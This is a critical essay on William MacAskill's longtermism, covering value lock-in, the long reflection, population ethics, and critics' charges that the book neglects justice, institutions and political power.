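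### A morally exploratory world

MacAskill wants a morally exploratory world, a society arranged so that people can keep finding and adopting better moral views. He does not want to lock in the values of today's liberal democracies. If the Nazis had won the war, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser quotes a passage in which MacAskill says that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for open-minded values, but that it would be even better to remove the risk of lock-in altogether.

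MacAskill's ideal is what he calls the long reflection, a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good society would be. Humanity would wait until it had done this before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. In the meantime, he wants people to keep their options open, protect the kinds of free speech that help better ideas spread, and increase cultural and political diversity. He also suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, by analogy with antitrust law.

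He also favours political experiments such as charter cities, which operate under different laws from the country around them. His example is Shenzhen, which Deng Xiaoping's government made a special economic zone. Income per person there rose from $122 in 1980 to $29,498 in 2019. But MacAskill concedes in his notes that special economic zones have not, on average, grown faster than the countries that contain them. Schliesser objects that this is the only political experiment the book mentions with approval, and that it leaves out the Tiananmen massacre. Shenzhen is a poor model for moral exploration because it tested economic policies under a government that kept control of politics, and growth is weak evidence that a society has found better values.

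Keeping the future open also creates what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. If nobody restricts competition between cultures, an aggressive ideology might defeat the rest and then suppress them. Preventing this kind of lock-in requires locking in some institutions and ideas.

The best solution is to lock in procedures and leave the results open. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that would resist every source of change except a few that its members endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Procedures are not neutral, though. The review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* points out that openness is itself a controversial value, which future people may regret, although its author still considers openness the most prudent choice. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his August 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill warns that a worldwide commitment to a few minimal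 norms could gradually lead to a much more thorough lock-in. This suggests letting later generations repeal even the protective rules, perhaps by a large majority, though that would weaken the protection somewhat.

### Would one power have to take over?

On the day the book came out, the economist Robin Hanson argued in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill had confused two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids change, while in the other, long competition with nobody in charge makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson doubts that immortality would produce a takeover or stable values, because firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely yet their values change, and software needs constant repair. He thinks only a sudden leap in a single AI's abilities would give one power enough control, and he considers such a leap unlikely.

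Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough, but *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't rely on it. A firm's values change partly because new people replace its founders, and the paper describes ways to check each successor against the original. The argument doesn't require a sudden leap either, since human-level AI would be sufficient. It does assume that some institution is already dominant, and Hanson can fairly ask how that would happen. The two processes can also occur in sequence, with competition between states ending when one of them wins.

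Hanson's objection to the remedies is more damaging. A body strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to hold the world in a long reflection, might become the permanent central power that MacAskill fears. Hanson complains that MacAskill never considers this risk. MacAskill comes close with the lock-in paradox, but he uses it to argue for fixing some rules and doesn't warn about whoever enforces them. A defender could say that population limits and free speech spread power out, and that many states could enforce them together. This is a reason to prefer narrow rules with several enforcers over a single world authority in charge of the long reflection.

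Schliesser objects to the premise in *AGI and Lock-in* that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. He takes this to mean that lock-in requires something close to world peace, which he thinks is a utopian assumption in a century of climate stress. The best reply is that the paper offers agreement as only one sufficient condition. Conquest would also be sufficient, and it requires no agreement. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill adds that a single country could entrench its values at home and later become dominant, or that rivals could sign treaties for AGI systems to enforce. These additions answer the claim that lock-in needs peace, but they don't show that any of the routes is likely.

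### Is the present unusually open?

Schliesser also complains that MacAskill never offers a measure of plasticity. MacAskill calls the present a global equivalent of the Hundred Schools (p. 79), but elsewhere he writes of its "homogeneity" (p. 96), which seems to point the other way. The best reply, which Prospect's review of the book brings out, is that people today can reach almost any society on Earth, whereas a Roman had no easy way to influence Han China. The present could therefore be unusually easy to influence even if it is less diverse than the past. However, the same connections help one culture crowd out the others, and the book gives no way to tell which effect is stronger.

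The Hundred Schools period is also called the Warring States period. Schliesser infers that the absence of an empire helped keep different values alive, and he thinks anyone worried about rigidity should study the institutions that sustain pluralism. He finds that MacAskill instead treats technology as the cause of lock-in, even though technologies such as writing led to an explosion of new ideas.

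The point about technology has a good answer. AGI could preserve almost any values, which is why it matters who controls it and what they want. The point about institutions is harder to answer, because MacAskill proposes institutional remedies without explaining which arrangements have preserved disagreement in the past, or why. A much friendlier review, Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, finds a similar gap. Its author thinks modern progress followed the rise of free speech, free markets, toleration and the rule of law, and notes that MacAskill doesn't directly say which changes produced that progress.

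### Can anyone steer?

Even if values can still change and will one day become permanent, it doesn't follow that anyone can choose which values last. Reich and Manuali, in *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review in the journal *Democracy*, observe that contingent history might be random. An event can depend on a few actions even if nobody can predict what those actions will lead to.

MacAskill's best answer is that lock-in reduces how much we need to predict. A thinker in China's Warring States period who hoped to shape modern China had to foresee more than two thousand years of accidents. Someone who influences the goals of a lasting institution needs to foresee events only until its founding, because the institution then preserves those goals. He also thinks that changes in values have unusually predictable effects, since people who hold a value tend to promote it. But this does little for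 a reformer whose ideas must survive several more centuries of politics before lock-in.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly before settling into one slot. The comparison is a good reply to the view that values must keep changing because they always have. It doesn't answer Reich and Manuali, because it gives no reason to think people can choose which values last.

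*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to his 2025 essays, makes a related criticism. It accepts that events this century could have lasting effects that depend on the path history takes, but finds no evidence that we can predict whether those effects will be good. This is slightly too harsh. MacAskill argues that people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. If so, making a permanent global dictatorship less likely predictably improves the future. Predicting which of several tolerable futures would be best after a million years is much harder, so the case for trying to steer the future is stronger when the aim is to avoid terrible outcomes.

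### How MacAskill has revised the case

MacAskill now prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", because "lock-in" suggests a condition that nobody can leave, and he is at least as worried about rulers who could change a society but never want to. He also accepts a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, under which values lock in when many outcomes were possible beforehand and far fewer are possible afterwards. This definition makes lock-in a matter of degree and suggests that a measure of plasticity would have to count the range of futures that still have a real chance.

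MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this fall to causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking control from people. The figure is his judgement, but it is more modest than the book's image of glass that cools and sets.

The 2025 essay describes more ways for values to last. Rulers might live indefinitely. People might edit their own beliefs so that no evidence could change them. Parents and governments might choose the values of the next generation, and a dictator would have little need to spy on citizens designed to approve of him. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die, and suggests that moral progress may likewise depend on new people who grow up without too much pressure to agree with their elders. Settling space could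 also make the distribution of power permanent, if star systems are easy to defend and the first owners keep them.

Permanent control could come in stages. In MacAskill's example, a world government secures its position for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then secures another forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. If each term is twice as long as the last, seventeen terms cover more than a million years. If every term independently had a 95 per cent chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, the government would still have about a 42 per cent chance of lasting through all seventeen. The weakest assumption is that the terms keep doubling, since ten secure years may not be enough to secure twenty more.

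MacAskill has also become less convinced that extinction is a special case. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation eventually, and that if none did, aliens might settle our part of the universe. If we expect these replacements to be about as good as us, preventing extinction is perhaps 75 per cent less valuable than it first appears. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues more broadly that reducing existential risk should not be the overwhelming focus of work on the long-term future, because people can also influence which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

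The remedies have changed too. In *Viatopia*, a January 2026 essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposes aiming for a halfway stage in which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that is. This keeps the purpose of the long reflection without committing anyone to centuries of waiting. His 2025 series *Better Futures* covers the governance of space, collective decision-making and AI that helps people to deliberate, and Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists a 2026 proposal for a global convention to govern very rapid progress in AI. These topics are closer to the institutional questions that Schliesser found missing from the book. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill writes that the case for this work ultimately depends on how compelling the concrete actions are, and he calls those he lists only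 potential actions for now.

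## Does the book neglect justice and political power?

MacAskill's remedies for lock-in depend on institutions, and several critics complain that he neglects both how institutions work and the injustice that existing ones produce. *The New Moral Mathematics*, one of the most discussed reviews, instead criticizes the book's population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and how well off. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, published the review in the Boston Review in August 2022.

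### Setiya on the number of future people

Setiya calculates that 8 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present size. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 8 million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should prefer it to saving a million people today. The argument works only if each extra happy life makes the world better, which Setiya doubts. He defends the intuition of neutrality, under which extra lives add nothing by themselves. He compares world peace, a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people, and extinction. Many people would see a bigger gap between peace and the disaster than between the disaster and extinction. Longtermists think the second gap is bigger, because extinction prevents trillions of births.

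Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, replies that neutrality has awkward results of its own. She takes it to mean that we can't rank a world with an extra good life against the same world without it. In one of her examples, we start with two people at welfare 3, raise one to 4 and add a third person at 1, which gives (3, 4, 1). This looks like an improvement, since one person gains and nobody loses. But (3, 3, 3) is more equal than (3, 4, 1) and has a higher total, so it is plausibly better, and neutrality implies that (3, 3, 3) is no better than the original pair. So (3, 4, 1) can't be better than the original pair either, which means the added life cancels out the existing person's gain. Neutrality may also prevent us from ranking world peace above extinction, even though peace would be far better for everyone now alive.

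Whoever is right, the book's case for improving values is largely unaffected. Setiya still thinks we should make the lives of future people better. In a passage Steele quotes, he concedes that we may be doing much less than we should about pandemics, nuclear war and value lock-in.

Setiya is also disturbed by how calmly MacAskill writes about disaster. The blog post *Population ethics* quotes his complaint that MacAskill expects society to survive a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and crops in most regions to survive the heat of fifteen degrees of warming. One of Setiya's reasons is that the Earth was last six degrees warmer than its preindustrial level 251 million years ago, but this is mistaken, since it was at least that warm about 50 million years ago. That more recent warmth doesn't show that a civilisation dependent on farming could cope with fifteen degrees.

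These objections concern numbers and risk rather than political power, but Setiya did raise injustice in a talk that December. According to the organisers' summary, Long Now Boston's *Longtermism at the Crossroads* (2022), he said that longtermism fails to address the harms of systemic injustice. He suggested caring about whether the human story continues instead of the number of lives, partly because humanity has unfinished business, including the world's injustice.

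### "A colossal injustice"

On page 136, MacAskill considers warming of seven to ten degrees. He writes that it would do enormous harm to poor tropical countries, which have contributed least to climate change, and that "this would be a colossal injustice". He then returns to whether civilisation would collapse, and argues that richer countries could adapt.

Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, calls this "literally the only time" the book confronts injustice. He would have expected it to lead to a discussion of reparations, or at least prevention. He also objects that MacAskill places the injustice in the future, although its effects are already visible.

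"The only time" is an exaggeration. The abolition chapter is about one of the worst injustices in history, as even the hostile *What We Owe the Past* acknowledges. Schliesser's narrower complaint is more convincing. MacAskill repeatedly argues for cutting emissions, but he doesn't return to what the countries that caused the damage owe the countries that suffer it.

Schliesser offers three explanations. The first is that future people are so numerous that longtermists have no reason to give special attention to present victims. MacAskill says repeatedly that we should not sacrifice present people to an uncertain future, but Schliesser answers that not sacrificing people is different from repairing harm already done to them. The second is that longtermists consider only the future, so compensation for the effects of colonialism and industrialisation seems an inefficient use of money. The third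 is that the book's "we" seems to refer to all humanity but leaves out the victims, which becomes explicit when MacAskill describes his likely readers (p. 194).

MacAskill could have avoided the problem with "we" by writing for different readers. The problem with the past is more fundamental, because a theory that judges actions only by their results can recommend compensation when it does good, but can't treat the original wrong as a reason in itself. The book's weaker longtermism isn't a complete theory of this kind, though, so someone can accept it and still believe that rich countries owe a debt to the countries they have harmed.

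Schliesser also complains that MacAskill has no theory of political institutions. MacAskill estimates a roughly one-in-three risk that a breakdown in international coordination will stall decarbonisation, and the same risk of prolonged technological stagnation. Schliesser thinks MacAskill treats these risks as independent, when a world war could cause both. If the two always occurred together instead of independently, the chance of both would rise from one in nine to one in three, but the chance of avoiding both would also rise, from four in nine to two in three.

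MacAskill doesn't say that the risks are independent, and he writes elsewhere that great-power war makes many other risks worse. But Schliesser also points out that the book uses phrases such as "the international system" and "international cooperation" without explaining what makes cooperation succeed or fail. This is a serious gap, because many of MacAskill's estimates depend on whether cooperation succeeds.

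### Is the neglect built into longtermism?

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research, admires Setiya's review but thinks it is not critical enough. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023), she objects that it treats longtermism as a set of ideas and not as an ideology with material effects. She makes the stronger claim that an uncritical attitude to existing political and economic institutions is part of longtermism's "philosophical DNA".

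She traces this attitude to effective altruism. Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, describes longtermism as a wider version of the same project of trying to optimise the good we do through scientific philanthropy. Critics had long complained that effective altruists assess single interventions, such as a health programme, by their effects on welfare, and neglect the structures that keep producing misery. Some effective altruists replied that they could, in principle, evaluate social movements too, and use the qualitative methods of sociology and political theory.

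Crary thinks effective altruists' method rules this reply out. To compare benefits across countries, species and centuries, they adopt a detached "point of view of the universe". She argues that this standpoint prevents anyone from recognising the wrongs that anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements protest against, because understanding those wrongs requires knowledge of their history and of the social mechanisms that reproduce them. Those mechanisms also hide the suffering they cause, so an outsider's calculation may strengthen them.

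Crary makes a good argument against relying on abstract reasoning alone, but longtermists don't have to do that. They can be impartial about whose interests count and still learn about oppression from historians and from the oppressed. If Anderson is right that powerful people reason about morality with a bias in their own favour, anyone who wants to be impartial has a special reason to listen to those without power.

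Crary's examples from the book are better evidence of an omission. The ways of cutting emissions that MacAskill discusses, including clean energy and internationally coordinated schemes, all fit within existing economic arrangements. He mentions youth activism only because it can increase support for climate pledges. He does say (p. 232) that we need "companies like Shell to go out of business", and he calls this systemic change. Crary dismisses the remark as empty rhetoric because he then recommends donating to effective non-profits. Her dismissal is too harsh, since donations can pay for political campaigns. But that still leaves open how a campaign would defeat a company with so much to lose, a question that the history of abolition could have helped him answer.

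Crary also objects to treating AI and engineered pathogens as more urgent than climate change on the grounds that they are more likely to kill everyone. She says her argument applies to both weak and strong longtermism, but this part applies much better to the strong version. Under strong longtermism, the far future outweighs everything else, so a disaster that humanity survives matters mainly for its effects on later centuries. Weak longtermism makes the far future one key priority among several, so present victims can be another.

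Crary's most troubling example comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, in which he argued that saving lives in rich countries is substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor countries, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and economically productive. He later added a note denying that their lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally prioritise worse-off countries. Crary replies that he hasn't disavowed the reasoning. Anyone who values lives for their effects on the far future needs some independent principle of fairness to rule out such conclusions.

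By 2026 Crary had extended her criticism to the AI industry. Her talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026) addressed the role of her own profession. She gave it that April at a public event on doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy.

### Rich allies

The Logos essay *What We Owe the Past* argues that the politics of effective altruism reinforce structural inequality and antagonistic class relations. According to the essay, the word "capitalism" appears in MacAskill's book only in the title of Eric Williams's history, and almost all the book's practical advice is for individuals. The essay also questions MacAskill's view that values are malleable today, since a few powerful ideas may already dominate.

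Some critics agree with MacAskill that powerful people might use AI to make their own values permanent, and ask why he sides so readily with the powerful. In March 2022, MacAskill texted Elon Musk, who was interested in buying Twitter, to suggest Sam Bankman-Fried as a partner. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and funded longtermist projects. MacAskill told Musk that Bankman-Fried was worth $24 billion and vouched for him. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

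The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* calls longtermism a "parlor philosophy" for Silicon Valley. It says MacAskill's good future requires faster growth and technological progress "even at great cost", but he repeatedly says that we should not sacrifice present people. Rich people's approval of a view doesn't show that it is wrong. The manufacturers who supported abolition had little to lose from it, and that doesn't count against abolition.

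Critics have a stronger case against how longtermists spend money. FTX's Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, his main organisation. Crary objects that large foundations can decide what counts as good without answering to the public, and that their tax exemptions take money that voters could have directed. Longtermists should share this worry, because if it would be dangerous for a few people to lock in the world's values, it is also risky for a few donors to decide which ideas about the future receive money. But this is a fault in how the movement raised and spent its funds, and longtermism itself gives a reason to correct it.

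### Who appointed the longtermists?

Schliesser also charges longtermists with acting as humanity's legislators without its consent. Future people can't consent to anything we do, and every generation shapes the next whether it means to or not. MacAskill says we should act as trustees for future people because we can't give them political power. In his review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Joshua Stein reads the book as a warning against imposing our judgments on later generations, who may disagree with us and will probably have greater insight.

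This answer is reasonable for future people but not for present ones, who disagree about religion, family, nature and what a good future would contain. A trustee is normally appointed on set terms and answers to somebody, while longtermists appoint themselves. Their lack of accountability matters little when they write books, but much more if they persuade governments to adopt policies that most citizens would reject.

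### Judging institutions by their long-term effects

In *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023), Schmidt and Barrett admit that almost no political philosophy had engaged explicitly with longtermism. They make a case for institutional longtermism, the view that we should often give significant weight to institutions' expected long-term effects when we evaluate them.

Institutions are a natural subject for longtermists because they are powerful and tend to last. The American federal government's 2022 budget was about $6 trillion, and many former colonies still struggle with the dysfunctional institutions that colonisers installed. Focusing on institutions also avoids some objections to longtermism as a guide for individuals. A single donor may have only a tiny chance of affecting the far future, while a government usually has a much larger one. Asking a parent to weigh strangers' interests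 equally with her own children's seems excessive, but we already expect legislators not to favour their friends and family.

Schmidt and Barrett think the case is most secure over the next few thousand years. Extending it to millions of years requires more contested assumptions, for example that extinction risk will become very low if humanity survives the next century or so.

Schmidt and Barrett then ask whether the values that political philosophers care about could defeat institutional longtermism. According to an argument adapted from Greaves and MacAskill, these values could not. Saving many lives in an emergency can outweigh ordinary political principles, and the far future may contain trillions of lives, so the interests of future people should largely decide which institutions to choose. If this argument works, longtermism implies neglecting justice when the two conflict. Schmidt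 and Barrett call the argument powerful but say that many people find it hard to accept, and they look for ways the values might fit with longtermism instead.

Justice is difficult to fit into a general duty to do good because it concerns what we owe to particular people. If I have wronged you, justice may require that *I* compensate you, not just that somebody does. In practice, justice and doing good may often require the same actions. Pandemics harm disadvantaged people most, so preparing for them prevents injustice now. Unjust institutions are also hard to improve, because people who benefit from them shape them to protect their own interests.

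We may also have a general duty to promote justice wherever we can, including in the far future, but Schmidt and Barrett find this duty puzzling. If the duty is to prevent injustice, human extinction would fulfil it completely. If it is to increase the total amount of justice, we should create more people, although nobody thinks a country is more just because it is larger. It is also unclear who would suffer an injustice if future people never existed, so justice is a weaker reason to prevent extinction than to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway.

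The economist Tyler Cowen argues that longtermists should care much more about sustainable growth than about equality, because the benefits of growth compound. Schmidt and Daan Juijn reply that more equal societies probably emit less greenhouse gas and are less likely to let a rich elite capture their politics. If they are right, longtermists should support redistribution even if equality has no value in itself.

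The conflict with legitimacy is sharper. On the usual accounts, a government has the right to rule only if its citizens consent, it follows a fair democratic procedure, or it can justify its laws to all reasonable people. Citizens have not generally endorsed longtermist priorities. One response is that a grave enough threat makes emergency powers legitimate, but few theorists believe a government can gain the right to rule by doing enough good. Schmidt and Barrett add that a permanent state of emergency should alarm longtermists because it could lead to totalitarian rule.

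Another response is that governments must also be legitimate in the eyes of future people. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman objects that we don't rule future people, because they can repeal our laws. Lock-in would remove this objection, since people living under it couldn't repeal those laws. So the possibility of lock-in strengthens the case for giving future people some representation now, at least in decisions that nobody could later reverse.

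In a democracy, voters may reject longtermist policies, elections encourage politicians to think only a few years ahead, and future people have no vote on decisions that will affect them. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. This is weak evidence that democracy is the cause, since democracies also tend to be richer. Schmidt and Barrett argue more convincingly that if even experts can hardly predict the far future, they have little advantage over a large and varied group of citizens, so voters' ignorance of the future is a poor reason to take power away from them.

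Schmidt and Barrett describe these arguments as sketches for further research. The arguments show that a longtermist can take institutions seriously, but not that longtermism and justice always align. MacAskill had already written about political short-termism in a 2021 paper with Tyler John, which Schmidt and Barrett cite, so the book's thin treatment of institutions was a choice about what to include.

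### Would preventing a takeover make society just?

Since the book, MacAskill has paid far more attention to dictators and the distribution of power, so it would no longer be fair to say that he ignores who rules. But stopping a takeover is different from ending structural injustice, which results from how institutions and economic relations are arranged. Climate change is a clear example, because rich countries damaged poor ones without anyone seizing power. Countless firms, governments and households produced the emissions through their ordinary business. Tropical farmers could still suffer the damage in a world with free elections, competing states and no prospect of a dictator.

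The two concerns overlap. Schmidt and Barrett cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe a vicious cycle in which a small group that extracts wealth from an economy gains control of its politics, then makes the economy more extractive. If AI makes it easier for such a group to stay in charge, longtermists have a strong reason to reduce extreme inequality before that happens. Republican political philosophers hold that a person is unfree whenever somebody else has uncontrolled power to interfere with her, even if nobody uses it. On this view, a would-be dictator and an employer with unchecked power over his workers threaten the same kind of freedom, though on very different scales.

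But the victims of an injustice may have little influence on the far future. A small, poor country losing its farmland is unlikely to produce a global dictator, and helping it may do nothing to prevent one. If longtermists care about structural injustice only because it makes a takeover more likely, they have little reason to help that country. To answer Schliesser and Crary fully, they would have to accept that rich countries owe it repair even if that wouldn't change the far future. The book's weaker form of longtermism allows this, but MacAskill doesn't say how much such obligations should count against the interests of future people.
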